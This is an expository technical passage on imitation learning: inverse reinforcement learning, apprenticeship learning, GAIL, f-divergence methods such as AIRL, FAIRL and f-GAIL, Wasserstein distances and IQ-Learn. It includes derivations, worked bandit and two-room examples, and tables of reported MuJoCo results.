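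If the expert gives every action nonzero probability, the multipliers have a closed form. At the solution, r must equal the gradient of −H at ρ_E plus any term perpendicular to the set of occupancy measures. The gradient is log π_E(a|s), which is the Shannon version of Jeon and colleagues' reward t. The perpendicular terms are potential shaping. IRL without a cost penalty therefore recovers t only up to potential shaping.

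Classic IRL algorithms search for the reward by dual ascent. They solve the reinforcement learning problem for a fixed reward, then change the reward in proportion to ρ_E − ρ, which raises it for state-action pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner. In the bandit whose expert picks the arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a learner that starts from zero reward picks each arm with probability 0.25. The first update, with a step size of 1, sets the rewards to −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15, and the learner's probabilities move to about 0.21, 0.24, 0.26 and 0.29. Further updates bring them to the expert's probabilities.

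Exact matching rules out every pair that is missing from the recordings, and it may also be impossible. If the dynamics are random, an estimate of ρ_E from a few recordings will usually violate the flow constraints, so no policy can match it. Exact matching also requires one constraint for each state-action pair, which defeats the purpose of representing a policy with a neural network.

### Restricting the reward to a class

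The learner can instead forbid all rewards outside some convex class. The penalty ψ is then zero inside the class and infinite outside it, and its conjugate is

maximum over r in the class of (ρ_E − ρ)·r,

the largest amount by which the expert beats the learner under any permitted reward. Minimizing this quantity is apprenticeship learning, which is older than Ho and Ermon's theory. Its aim is a policy that does at least as well as the expert under a true reward that the learner doesn't know but assumes to be in the class.

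Abbeel and Ng (2004) introduced this approach in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, with highway driving as the motivating example. They argued that a competent driver can list what matters, such as collisions and lane position, but can't say how much each matters. They therefore assumed a reward w·φ(s), where φ(s) is a vector of k known state features and w is an unknown weight vector. If the Euclidean length of w is at most 1, the conjugate is the Euclidean distance between the expert's and the learner's average discounted features.

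Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly looks for the reward weights under which the expert beats all earlier policies by the widest margin, trains an optimal policy for those weights, and stops when the margin falls below ε. It then mixes the policies to bring their average features as close as possible to the expert's. For normalized returns and k features, (2k/ε²) log(2k/δ) recorded trajectories are enough to come within ε of the expert with probability 1 − δ. This bound does not depend on the number of states, and one of their test grids had 16,384 states but only 64 features. They point out that the weights may still be wrong, since the guarantee depends only on matching the features.

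Matching the features of a poor expert yields a poor apprentice. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), avoid this by requiring that the weights be non-negative and sum to one. The user then has to know whether each feature is good or bad, but not how important it is. The conjugate becomes the learner's shortfall on its worst single feature, which is negative if the learner beats the expert on every feature. They treat the problem as a game in which the apprentice picks a policy and an adversary picks the weights. Their algorithm needs a number of iterations proportional to log k, compared with k log k in Abbeel and Ng's bound, and it can run without an expert by maximizing the worst-case feature. Syed and colleagues note in their linear-programming version that the resulting policy can be very different from the expert's.

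All of this depends on the class containing something close to the true reward. Suppose the only feature of the two-room building is which room the robot is in. With γ = 0.5, the coin-tossing expert and a robot that crosses at every step both spend 2/3 of their discounted time in the left room and 1/3 in the right, so every reward in the class gives them the same return. If the true reward subtracts 1 for each crossing, the expert loses 1/3 to crossings and the other robot loses 1. Adding entropy doesn't fix this, because the most random policy with the same room shares also crosses back some of the time.

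Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the largest error in the class's best approximation of the true reward. Ho and Ermon attribute the weakness to the implicit IRL step, which has to encode the expert's behaviour as a member of the class. Any information about that behaviour that the class can't express is therefore lost before reinforcement learning begins.

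The restricted classes scale well. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) sample trajectories from the current policy, find the permitted reward under which the policy falls furthest short of the expert, and take one step to improve the policy on that reward. They therefore don't have to solve a reinforcement learning problem for every candidate reward. The step follows the gradient of the full worst-case objective, because a small change in the policy affects the maximum only through the return under the current worst-case reward. For the linear and convex classes, this worst-case reward has a simple formula.

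Gradients estimated from samples are noisy, so Ho and colleagues take each step with trust region policy optimization (TRPO). This reinforcement learning algorithm limits the KL divergence between the old and the new policy, averaged over the sampled states. They used it to train neural network policies on observations with more than 600 continuous features. GAIL uses the same loop with a different class of rewards.

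### The GAIL penalty

Ho and Ermon wanted a penalty that allows almost any reward but doesn't demand exact matching. In terms of rewards, their choice is

ψ_GA(r) = Σ ρ_E(s,a) g(r(s,a)),  with g(x) = x − log(1 − e^(−x)),

if every reward is positive, and infinity otherwise. It is an average over the expert's own state-action pairs, so it adapts to the demonstrations, which a fixed class can't do.

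The function g heavily penalizes rewards near zero, with values of about 4.6 at a reward of 0.01 and 2.5 at 0.1. It reaches its minimum of log 4 (about 1.39) at a reward of log 2 (about 0.69), then rises slowly to about 3.05 at a reward of 3. It therefore discourages treating the expert's actions as nearly worthless and, more gently, exaggerating their value. On state-action pairs the expert never visits, the only restriction is that the reward be positive.

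To find the conjugate, take one pair at a time. The terms with r are

(ρ_E − ρ) r − ρ_E [ r − log(1 − e^(−r)) ] = −ρ r + ρ_E log(1 − e^(−r)).

Now write D for 1 − e^(−r), which lies between 0 and 1. Then r = −log(1 − D), and the sum over all pairs becomes

ψ_GA*(ρ_E − ρ) = maximum over D of Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ log(1 − D) ].

This is the log-likelihood of a classifier that receives pairs from both policies and reports the probability D(s,a) that a pair came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, so their cost is log D. They derived ψ_GA from the logistic loss, the standard loss for such classifiers. The same construction turns other classification losses into penalties whose conjugates are other f-divergences.

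The best classifier is D = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ), which makes the reward log(1 + ρ_E/ρ). Substituting it gives

ψ_GA*(ρ_E − ρ) = KL(ρ_E‖m) + KL(ρ‖m) − log 4,

where m is the average of ρ_E and ρ. The sum of the two KL divergences is the Jensen-Shannon divergence as Ho and Ermon define it; many textbooks halve it. It is zero only when the occupancy measures are equal, so a learner that minimizes it can in principle imitate any expert exactly, and it never exceeds log 4, so no unseen pair is forbidden.

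The robot in the earlier example should always stay in the left room, but it crosses with probability 0.01 at each step and never returns, with γ = 0.99. The Tsallis version of the Bregman divergence D_Ω̄ was about 0.0001 because the robot's action probabilities are almost right, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.43. The best classifier assigns a reward of about 1.10 to staying left and a reward approaching zero to everything else, so a policy trained to increase this reward learns to stop crossing.

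### How GAIL trains

GAIL takes its name from generative adversarial networks (GANs, 2014), in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL, the policy plays the generator's part and the classifier D is the discriminator. The full objective, with an entropy weight λ, is

minimize over π, maximize over D:  Σ [ ρ_E log D + ρ log(1 − D) ] − λH(π).

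Training starts from random weights for both networks. In each iteration the learner runs its current policy in the environment and records the trajectories. The discriminator then takes one gradient step to raise D on the expert's pairs and lower it on the learner's.

The learner next scores its own trajectories with the reward −log(1 − D(s,a)). It estimates the Q-value of each recorded action by summing the discounted rewards that followed, then shifts probability towards actions with high estimates. TRPO limits the size of this shift, and if λ is positive, a further term favours a more random policy. The next iteration begins with fresh trajectories because the policy has changed since the old ones were collected.

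GANs can pass gradients from the discriminator straight into the generator. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Bhattacharyya, Wulfe and colleagues, 2020) points out that GAIL can't, because it treats the environment as a black box, so it needs reinforcement learning for the policy step.

In dual ascent, classic IRL solves the whole policy problem for each small change to the reward, whereas GAIL alternates small updates to the reward and the policy. Its discriminator is trained to distinguish the current policy's behaviour from the expert's, and Ho and Ermon describe it as a local cost function.

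The guarantee from Proposition 3.2 is also weaker in practice. The proof applies to finite environments and to optimization over all occupancy measures and all rewards. When the policy and discriminator are neural networks, the objective is no longer convex in the policy's weights or concave in the discriminator's weights, so the alternating steps may not reach the saddle point.

### The 2016 experiments

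Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control tasks. Three were classic reinforcement learning problems (balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum and driving an underpowered car up a hill), and six used the MuJoCo simulator. The experts were policies trained with TRPO on each task's true reward. Most datasets had between 1 and 25 expert trajectories, but those for Humanoid, the hardest task, had 80 to 240.

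According to *Mimicking Better by Matching the Approximate Action Distribution* (2023), the original implementation kept only one in every 20 state-action pairs from the expert's trajectories. A 1,000-step episode therefore yielded 50 pairs, and four such trajectories yielded about 200.

The comparison methods were behavioural cloning and the algorithm of Ho and colleagues, run with each of the two restricted reward classes. All policies had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. The table gives average scores (higher is better) on the MuJoCo tasks with the smallest dataset and an entropy weight of zero.

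| Task (trajectories) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | Linear class | Convex class | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 |
| Hopper (4) | 14 | 3,571 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 |
| Walker (4) | 1 | 6,717 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 |
| Ant (4) | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid (80) | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 |
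| Reacher (4) | −43 | −4 | −11 | not reported | not reported | −67 |

On the five locomotion tasks, GAIL's average score was above 70% of the expert's at every dataset size. The restricted classes did well on Hopper, fell short on Humanoid and did worse than random actions on Ant, which fits the argument that a small class can't express every expert's reward. Cloning improved with more data on most tasks, but on Humanoid it stayed below 60% of the expert's score even with 240 trajectories.

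Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target, was the exception. With four trajectories, cloning came fairly close to the expert, while GAIL did worse than a random policy. With 11 trajectories the two performed about equally, and with 18 cloning did better again.

The methods differed less on the three classic tasks. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always did better than the alternatives on these tasks, but in their results the linear class did slightly better than GAIL on the car task with 1, 4 and 10 trajectories. These differences are well within the spread.

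The scores for the five locomotion tasks are averages over 50 episodes from a single training run, whereas those for the other four tasks are averaged over several runs. Some of the differences in the locomotion scores could therefore be due to luck. For example, cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but only 1,264 with 18. GAIL's lead on HalfCheetah and Humanoid is too large and consistent to be luck, but its near-tie with the convex class on Walker is weak evidence about how the two compare.

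The experts may also have been easier to imitate than people are. After training more than 500,000 agents, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) concluded in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that demonstrations from trained policies are a poor substitute for human ones, and that algorithms chosen using these artificial demonstrations may do badly on human data. Bhattacharyya and colleagues, however, applied GAIL to recordings of human highway drivers. They extended it to handle several interacting cars, to penalize behaviour that domain knowledge rules out, and to separate individual driving styles.

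GAIL needed few demonstrations but many interactions with the environment. It used 25 million state-action pairs on HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Ant, and 75 million on Humanoid, about as many as TRPO needs when it has the true reward. Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, attribute this to TRPO's reliance on fresh trajectories. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning would speed up learning considerably. *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) cites a later report that this works less well than plain GAIL, and proposes keeping a behavioral cloning term in the loss throughout training.

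### The missing entropy term

Ho and Ermon set the entropy weight λ to zero on every task except Reacher, so the successes on the locomotion tasks are evidence that the cost penalty can work without an entropy bonus. TRPO still limited how far each update could move the policy from the previous one, but that limit is not an assumption about what the expert optimizes. On Reacher with four trajectories, raising λ from zero to 0.001 improved the average score from −67 to −32, a statistically significant gain, while a weight of 0.01 gave −47. Behavioral cloning still did much better.

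Imitation still works with λ set to zero, since the Jensen-Shannon divergence still has its minimum where the learner matches the expert. But setting λ to zero removes the strict convexity that Proposition 3.2 uses to recover the policy from the IRL reward. If the expert visits every state-action pair, the exact solution of the IRL step with ψ_GA and no entropy is a constant reward of log 2, which makes every policy optimal.

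This did not interfere with Ho and Ermon's goal of obtaining a policy without first learning a cost function. Every GAIL score they report comes from a policy trained alongside its discriminator. They did not train a new policy on a frozen discriminator, so their experiments provide no evidence that the discriminator's output can serve as a reusable reward.

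## f-divergence imitation methods and the rewards they train on

The GAIL penalty averages a function of the reward over the expert's state-action pairs, and the penalty's conjugate is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. Other functions give other f-divergences, and several later methods keep GAIL's training loop but change the function. The function determines how much the learner's reward changes when the learner visits a state-action pair more or less often than the expert does.

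### How a convex function becomes a cost penalty

Write w for the ratio ρ(s,a)/ρ_E(s,a), which is 2 where the learner goes twice as often as the expert. In this notation, the f-divergence for a convex function f with f(1) = 0 is

D_f(ρ‖ρ_E) = Σ ρ_E f(w).

A learner has samples from the two occupancy measures but doesn't know their ratio. The variational form gets round this. Since f is convex, f(w) is the maximum over u of uw − f*(u), where f* is the conjugate of f. Setting r = −u and φ(r) = −f*(−r) gives

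D_f(ρ‖ρ_E) = maximum over r of Σ [ ρ_E φ(r) − ρ r ].

The first term averages over the expert's pairs and the second over the learner's, so both can be estimated from samples. If r has to be a neural network of limited size, the maximum is a lower bound on the divergence.

The joint objective for IRL contains the same expression. With the cost penalty

ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [ r − φ(r) ],

the terms (ρ_E − ρ)·r − ψ(r) reduce to Σ [ ρ_E φ(r) − ρ r ]. Choosing f is therefore the same as choosing a cost penalty averaged over the expert's data. Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, derived this for costs, and Garg and colleagues did so for rewards. The formulas below are from Garg and colleagues, with the permitted range of r added where it matters. The last column gives the limit of the reward on pairs that the learner visits and the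 expert never does.

| Divergence | f(w) | φ(r) | Optimal reward | Reward where the expert never goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL, KL(ρ_E‖ρ) | −log w | 1 + log r, for r > 0 | 1/w | 0 |
| Reverse KL, KL(ρ‖ρ_E) | w log w | −e^(−r−1) | −1 − log w | −∞ |
| Jensen-Shannon | w log w − (w + 1) log((w + 1)/2) | log(2 − e^(−r)), for r > −log 2 | log((1 + 1/w)/2) | −log 2 |
| Squared Hellinger | (√w − 1)² | r/(1 + r), for r > −1 | 1/√w − 1 | −1 |
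| Pearson chi-squared | (w − 1)² | r − r²/4 | 2(1 − w) | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ abs(w − 1) | r, for −½ ≤ r ≤ ½ | ½ sign(1 − w) | −½ |

The two KL rows are easy to check by hand. For forward KL, the expression to maximize on each pair is ρ_E(1 + log r) − ρr. Its derivative, ρ_E/r − ρ, is zero at r = ρ_E/ρ = 1/w. Substituting this gives ρ_E log(ρ_E/ρ), which sums to KL(ρ_E‖ρ). For reverse KL, the expression is −ρ_E e^(−r−1) − ρr, whose derivative is zero when e^(−r−1) = w, so r = −1 − log w. Substituting this gives −ρ + ρ + ρ log w = ρ log w, which sums to KL(ρ‖ρ_E).

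The Jensen-Shannon reward is GAIL's log(1 + ρ_E/ρ) minus the constant log 2. The constant can change the best policy only if the policy can affect episode length.

### A reward that moves with the learner

In every row, the optimal reward is −f′(w), which is also the negative of the derivative of the divergence with respect to ρ(s,a). (For total variation, f has a kink at w = 1, where any reward between −½ and ½ is optimal.) A small policy change that increases the expected reward therefore reduces the divergence, but a large change may not, because the reward depends on the learner's current occupancy measure.

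In the bandit whose expert picks four arms with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a learner that picks each arm with probability 0.25 gets chi-squared rewards of −3, −0.5, 0.33 and 0.75. A policy that maximized these rewards would always pick the fourth arm. For that policy, w on the fourth arm is 2.5, so the arm's reward falls to −3 and the reward of every other arm rises to 2, even though the expert has not changed.

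These methods therefore re-estimate the reward throughout training. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) divides this into density ratio estimation, in which a classifier estimates log(ρ_E/ρ) from fresh trajectories, and reward assignment, in which a fixed formula turns that estimate into a reward. The same classifier can be used for every row of the table. If the learner matches the expert, w is 1 everywhere and the reward is constant.

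The derivative can also be used to test new reward formulas. If a reward always falls as w rises, it is −f′ for some convex f, and small steps on it reduce that f-divergence. No convex f gives a reward that rises with w over some range.

### Trajectories and behavioural cloning

In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) argue that the real aim is to match the expert's distribution over whole trajectories. The number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with the number of steps, so they compare state-action distributions averaged over time instead. They prove that the divergence between these averaged distributions is never larger than the divergence between the trajectory distributions, because averaging discards information.

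Two policies can have the same occupancy measure but different trajectory distributions. Suppose one robot tosses a fair coin once, at the start, to decide whether to leave the left room immediately or stay there forever, and another stays in the left room with probability 2/3 at each step. When γ is 0.5, their occupancy measures are the same, so every f-divergence between those measures is zero. Their trajectory distributions differ because only the second robot can cross at a later step, such as the tenth.

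The forward KL divergence between the expert's and learner's trajectory distributions equals T times the average of KL(π_E‖π) over the expert's states, because the transition probabilities are the same for both and cancel. Behavioural cloning minimizes this average, so Ke and colleagues classify it as a forward KL method.

Ghasemipour and colleagues instead describe cloning as matching only the actions. Between occupancy measures, forward KL has two parts:

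KL(ρ_E‖ρ) = KL(ρ_E(s)‖ρ(s)) + the cloning loss.

Cloning leaves out the first part, the mismatch in states. However, the inequality between the trajectory and average divergences implies that the whole sum is at most T times the cloning loss. A low cloning loss therefore still limits the mismatch in states, but the limit becomes looser as episodes get longer.

The reverse KL between trajectories is T times the average of KL(π‖π_E) over the learner's states. Estimating it requires the expert's action probabilities in states the expert may never have visited. Ke and colleagues propose asking the expert for labels in those states during training, as the older method DAgger does.

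### Two ways round an obstacle

All these divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert, so the choice between them matters most when an exact match is impossible. Ke and colleagues give the example of an expert who avoids a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. If the learner's steering must follow a bell curve of fixed width, the learner can center the curve on one side or between the two, but centering it between them puts most of the probability on hitting the tree.

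When the expert uses two routes, minimizing forward KL leads to a mode-covering policy, which covers both routes and the space between them, because forward KL is infinite if the learner never does something the expert does. Minimizing reverse KL leads to a mode-seeking policy, which picks one route, because reverse KL is infinite if the learner does something the expert never does.

Their three-armed bandit illustrates the same point. The expert picks arms a and b with probability 1/2 each and never picks c. The learner can always pick a, always pick b, or use a mixed policy that picks a and b with probability ε each and c otherwise. Forward KL is infinite for both single-arm policies, so minimizing it selects the mixed policy even if that policy almost always picks c. Reverse KL is log 2 for the single-arm policies and infinite for the mixed policy if it ever picks c. The Jensen-Shannon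 divergence is finite for all three, and is lower for the single-arm policies when ε < 1/4 and for the mixed policy when ε > 1/4.

Ke and colleagues also compared every available policy in a three-by-three grid with an undesirable centre square. The policy with the lowest reverse KL took one of the expert's routes, while those with the lowest forward KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence fell between the routes. Training with policy gradients gave the same pattern. One safe route is enough to get a car past a tree, but a simulation of how a population of drivers behaves would fail if it dropped half of their behaviour.

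Their MuJoCo experiments provide little evidence on this question, because the experts were trained policies with a single way of doing each task. Both the reverse KL method and GAIL also tended to get stuck, so Ke and colleagues mixed in the true reward, which an imitation learner wouldn't normally have, with a weight of 0.2. The reverse KL version then scored higher than GAIL on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah and about the same on Humanoid, Reacher and Walker.

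### f-MAX and the case for matching states

Ghasemipour and colleagues asked why adversarial methods need far fewer demonstrations than behavioral cloning when both recover the expert's policy with unlimited data. Their algorithm, f-MAX, alternates between estimating a chosen f-divergence and improving the policy on the corresponding reward. They showed that adversarial IRL (AIRL) is the reverse KL case. AIRL trains its policy on log D − log(1 − D). When the classifier D is optimal, this equals log(ρ_E/ρ), which is f-MAX's reverse KL reward plus 1.

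This left two possible explanations for AIRL's advantage over cloning. AIRL matches states as well as actions, which would help if the true reward in common tasks depends more on the state than on the action. It also uses reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, whereas cloning uses forward KL, which is mode-covering. To test these explanations separately, Ghasemipour and colleagues needed a method that matches states but uses forward KL.

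They concluded that f-MAX could not provide it. The forward KL reward is ρ_E/ρ. This reward is fixed during a policy step, so the learner can earn more by moving towards pairs where ρ_E/ρ is high. If the reward is instead re-estimated for every candidate policy, its average over the learner's own pairs is 1 for any policy that covers the expert's pairs, which leaves nothing to improve. Ke and colleagues trained policies on this objective in their bandit and grid.

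The replacement, FAIRL, uses the reward (ρ_E/ρ) log(ρ/ρ_E), or (log w)/w. Its average over the learner's pairs is −KL(ρ_E‖ρ), but it fails the derivative test because it rises with w until w reaches e, about 2.7. Suppose an expert picks two arms equally often and the learner picks them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The FAIRL rewards are 0.15 and −0.28, so a policy step makes the learner favour the first arm even more. The forward KL rewards are 0.83 and 1.25, which move the learner back towards the expert. FAIRL's reward falls as w grows, as it should, only on pairs that the learner visits more than e times as often as the expert, which are probably common early in training.

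The experiments used four MuJoCo tasks and 4, 16 or 32 expert trajectories, keeping one state-action pair in every 20. Each setting had three runs. The table gives average scores when each policy takes its most likely action. DAgger's expert labelled 8,000 of the learner's states in each of 200 rounds.

| Task | Cloning, 4 | AIRL, 4 | FAIRL, 4 | Cloning, 32 | AIRL, 32 | FAIRL, 32 | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
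| HalfCheetah | −62 | 8,043 | 7,924 | 872 | 8,347 | 8,302 | 8,418 |
| Ant | 82 | 6,024 | 6,607 | 147 | 5,984 | 6,365 | 6,978 |
| Walker | 1,804 | 3,979 | 4,297 | 726 | 4,433 | 4,807 | 4,874 |
| Hopper | 1,435 | 3,393 | 3,379 | 2,253 | 3,425 | 3,428 | 3,460 |

AIRL and FAIRL scored about the same, and both did far better than cloning. Ghasemipour and colleagues overstate this result when they call it conclusive evidence that the gain comes from matching states. FAIRL's policy steps do not follow the gradient of forward KL, so the comparison does not isolate the direction of the divergence. The researchers also chose which version of each policy to keep by its true return over 10 test episodes. And the cloning baseline looks weak, since its score on Walker fell when it had eight times as much data.

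The explanation is still plausible. DAgger uses the same kind of supervised learning as behavioral cloning but trains on states the learner visits, and it matched or beat the adversarial methods on all four tasks. Orsini and colleagues found that discriminators given only states do almost as well as those also given actions. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, the state-only discriminators did better.

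In the first stage of a later study, Orsini and colleagues found that the FAIRL reward performed much worse than the GAIL and AIRL rewards, and they dropped it. They suspect that its exponential term was the cause, because limiting the size of the reward improved FAIRL's performance considerably. Among the remaining rewards, AIRL's performed best with demonstrations from trained policies, and GAIL's performed best with human demonstrations.

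If matching the expert's states accounts for most of imitation's success, a designer can specify the states directly. Ghasemipour and colleagues replaced the expert with samples from hand-drawn distributions and trained a simulated arm to trace a sine wave. This is not strictly imitation, because different policies can visit the same states equally often.

### Learning the divergence

*f-GAIL* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) learns f during training. It adds a third neural network to the policy and the discriminator to represent the conjugate f*. The network's architecture forces f* to be convex, and after each update the algorithm shifts f* so that the minimum of f*(u) − u is zero, which is equivalent to f(1) = 0. Since each f corresponds to a cost penalty, f-GAIL in effect learns the penalty.

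f-GAIL trains the network for f* to make the estimated divergence as large as possible, on the theory that a larger divergence gives the learner more to correct. As stated, this objective is unbounded unless the learner already matches the expert, because multiplying f by 10 gives another valid f-divergence that is ten times as large. The divergence f-GAIL finds must therefore depend on the network and how long it is trained, as well as on the demonstrations.

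Zhang and colleagues compared it with methods that use a fixed divergence, including AIRL and RKL-VIM, the reverse KL method of Ke and colleagues. The table shows average scores on five of their six tasks with the smallest dataset.

| Task (trajectories) | Expert | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL | RKL-VIM | f-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (4) | 4,501 | 2,211 | 4,047 | 2,276 | 3,194 | 4,481 |
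| Hopper (4) | 3,593 | 3,129 | 1,413 | 2,328 | 1,200 | 2,996 |
| Reacher (4) | −4.5 | −31.3 | −33.0 | −17.4 | −20.7 | −16.7 |
| Walker (4) | 5,657 | 848 | 2,728 | 1,327 | 3,577 | 4,448 |
| Humanoid (80) | 10,400 | 5,391 | 7,268 | 7,034 | 5,772 | 9,180 |

Zhang and colleagues write that f-GAIL beat every baseline on every task. In their detailed results, a baseline was slightly ahead in 4 of 23 settings, but f-GAIL was still clearly the best method overall. Part of its lead may come from learning faster. On Hopper, each adversarial method generated 1 million state-action pairs during training, compared with 25 million in Ho and Ermon's experiments, where GAIL scored 3,614 with four trajectories.

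AIRL and RKL-VIM both minimize reverse KL but estimate it differently, and AIRL scored about 1.9 times as high on Hopper while RKL-VIM scored about 2.7 times as high on Walker. RKL-VIM's discriminator has to learn −ρ/ρ_E, which has no lower limit, and Ke and colleagues warn that this may take exponentially many samples. AIRL's classifier learns the logarithm of the ratio. How a method estimates a divergence can therefore matter as much as which divergence it minimizes. Garg and colleagues saw only small differences when they varied the divergence within IQ-Learn. On LunarLander, with one expert trajectory and ten runs, Jensen-Shannon, Hellinger and chi-squared did about equally well, and KL did worse.

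Chirra and colleagues searched for the reward formula directly. A language model proposed 200 formulas by combining and altering earlier ones, and each was scored by how closely the resulting policy matched the expert in a simplified Space Invaders game. With x = log(ρ_E/ρ), the winner was

r = ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1).

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. Chirra and colleagues attribute its success to its near-zero values for almost random behaviour. At x = −2 it is about 0.002, while GAIL's reward is about 0.13. On other simplified Atari games, this reward outscored the GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL rewards. On simulated robots, it had the highest mean score but a slightly lower median than AIRL. Whether it beat GAIL depended on how they regularized the discriminator, and it did so in three of five cases.

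In terms of w, the formula simplifies to 1/((1 + w)(1 + w²)), which falls as w rises. It therefore passes the derivative test, and small policy steps on it reduce an f-divergence, though not one with a familiar name. Chirra and colleagues, by contrast, say that the formula doesn't correspond to a valid f-divergence and so lacks theoretical guarantees.

### Wasserstein distance and restricted rewards

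The Wasserstein distance is outside the f-divergence family, so f-GAIL cannot find it. It is an integral probability metric, the kind of distance that results from restricting the reward to a class that contains −r whenever it contains r. Abbeel and Ng's limit on the length of the weight vector gives one such metric, and the limits on r in the total variation row of the table give another. The Wasserstein-1 distance comes from requiring that the rewards of any two state-action pairs differ by at most the distance between the pairs. It equals the least work needed to turn one occupancy measure into the other, where work is the probability moved times the distance it moves.

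Suppose an expert always stands at one end of a corridor, while one learner always stands 1 metre away and another 10 metres away. If we ignore actions, neither learner overlaps with the expert, so any given f-divergence has the same value for both. Their Wasserstein distances from the expert are 1 and 10 metres. The corresponding reward can be minus the distance to the expert, so it increases with every step towards the expert. The exact f-divergence reward is equally low everywhere except where the expert stands, although a neural network discriminator will often smooth it out.

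The disadvantage of the Wasserstein distance is that someone has to define the underlying distance, for example by deciding how many metres of position equal one radian of joint angle. Changing units changes the Wasserstein distance but leaves every f-divergence the same. However, Ke and colleagues note that integral probability metrics, which include the Wasserstein distance, can be measured directly from samples. Their definition already limits the class of functions, whereas limiting the class for an f-divergence makes the estimate a lower bound.

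In practice, many methods combine the two approaches. Ghasemipour et al. and Chirra et al. both trained their discriminators with a gradient penalty, which discourages sharp changes in their output and is a standard way to approximate the Wasserstein restriction. Their learners therefore trained on smoother rewards than the formulas in the table would give.

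## Inverse soft-Q learning with a chi-squared penalty

GAIL and related f-divergence methods alternate between training a discriminator and training a policy, and each must adapt as the other changes. Inverse soft-Q learning (IQ-Learn), introduced by Garg and colleagues in 2021, instead trains a single function Q that determines both a policy and a reward. It regularizes the policy by assuming that the expert's objective includes an entropy bonus, and it regularizes the reward with a squared penalty.

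### Soft Q-functions and the rewards they imply

A soft Q-function is the Q-function of a regularized MDP in which the policy penalty is negative Shannon entropy. For a policy π and a reward r, it satisfies

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V^π(s′)],  with V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − log π(a|s)].

The soft value V^π(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards and entropy from state s onwards. To find the action probabilities that maximize it for a given Q, set the derivative to zero, with a Lagrange multiplier to make the probabilities sum to one. The result is that Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) must be the same for every action. The best policy is therefore the softmax

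π_Q(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s)),  with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s,a).

This V(s), the log-sum-exp of the Q-values, is a smooth version of their maximum. Kang notes that it is at least the largest Q-value and exceeds it by at most the logarithm of the number of actions. For two actions with Q-values of 3 and 0, V(s) is 3.05.

Reinforcement learning starts from r and solves for Q. The inverse soft Bellman operator goes the other way:

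(T^π Q)(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)].

For a fixed policy and fixed dynamics, this map is one-to-one. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ give the same reward. The entropy terms cancel when we subtract one equation from the other, so the difference D = Q₁ − Q₂ at any pair equals γ times the average of D over the next pair. The largest absolute value of D is then at most γ times itself, so it must be zero. Every reward also has a matching Q. In matrix form, with P^π for the transitions between state-action pairs under π,

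Q = log π + (I − γP^π)⁻¹ (r − log π),

and the inverse exists because γ is below 1. The map remains one-to-one if π is the softmax of Q itself, since the regularized Bellman equation has exactly one solution for each reward.

For example, in the two-room building, let γ be 0.5, and let Q be log 3 for staying in the left room and 0 for everything else. The soft values are then log 4 in the left room and log 2 in the right.

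| Room and action | Q | Policy | Implied reward | Implied reward after adding 10 to Q in the right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, stay | 1.10 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Left, cross | 0 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −5.35 |
| Right, stay | 0 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 4.65 |
| Right, cross | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 9.31 |

Adding 10 to both Q-values in the right room doesn't change the policy, but it changes the reward by potential shaping. Each policy is therefore compatible with many Q-functions, each of which implies exactly one reward.

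### From two optimizations to one

With entropy as the policy regularizer, the joint objective for IRL is

(ρ_E − ρ)·r − H(ρ) − ψ(r),

which the learner maximizes over rewards and minimizes over policies. Substitute T^πQ for r. The terms that involve the learner's own behaviour are −(ρ·r + H(ρ)), and the sum in brackets is the average over ρ of

Q(s,a) − log π(a|s) − γV^π(s′).

Averaging the first two terms over the learner's actions gives V^π(s), so this is the average of V^π(s) − γV^π(s′). As with potential shaping, everything cancels along a trajectory except the value of the starting state s₀. This leaves (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)], which does not contain the learner's occupancy measure.

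Now take a cost penalty of the form used for f-divergences, ψ(r) = Σ ρ_E [r − φ(r)] with φ concave. The objective becomes

J(π,Q) = Σ ρ_E φ( Q(s,a) − γ E[V^π(s′)] ) − (1 − γ) E[V^π(s₀)].

The policy appears only through V^π, and

V^π(s) = V(s) − KL( π(·|s) ‖ π_Q(·|s) ).

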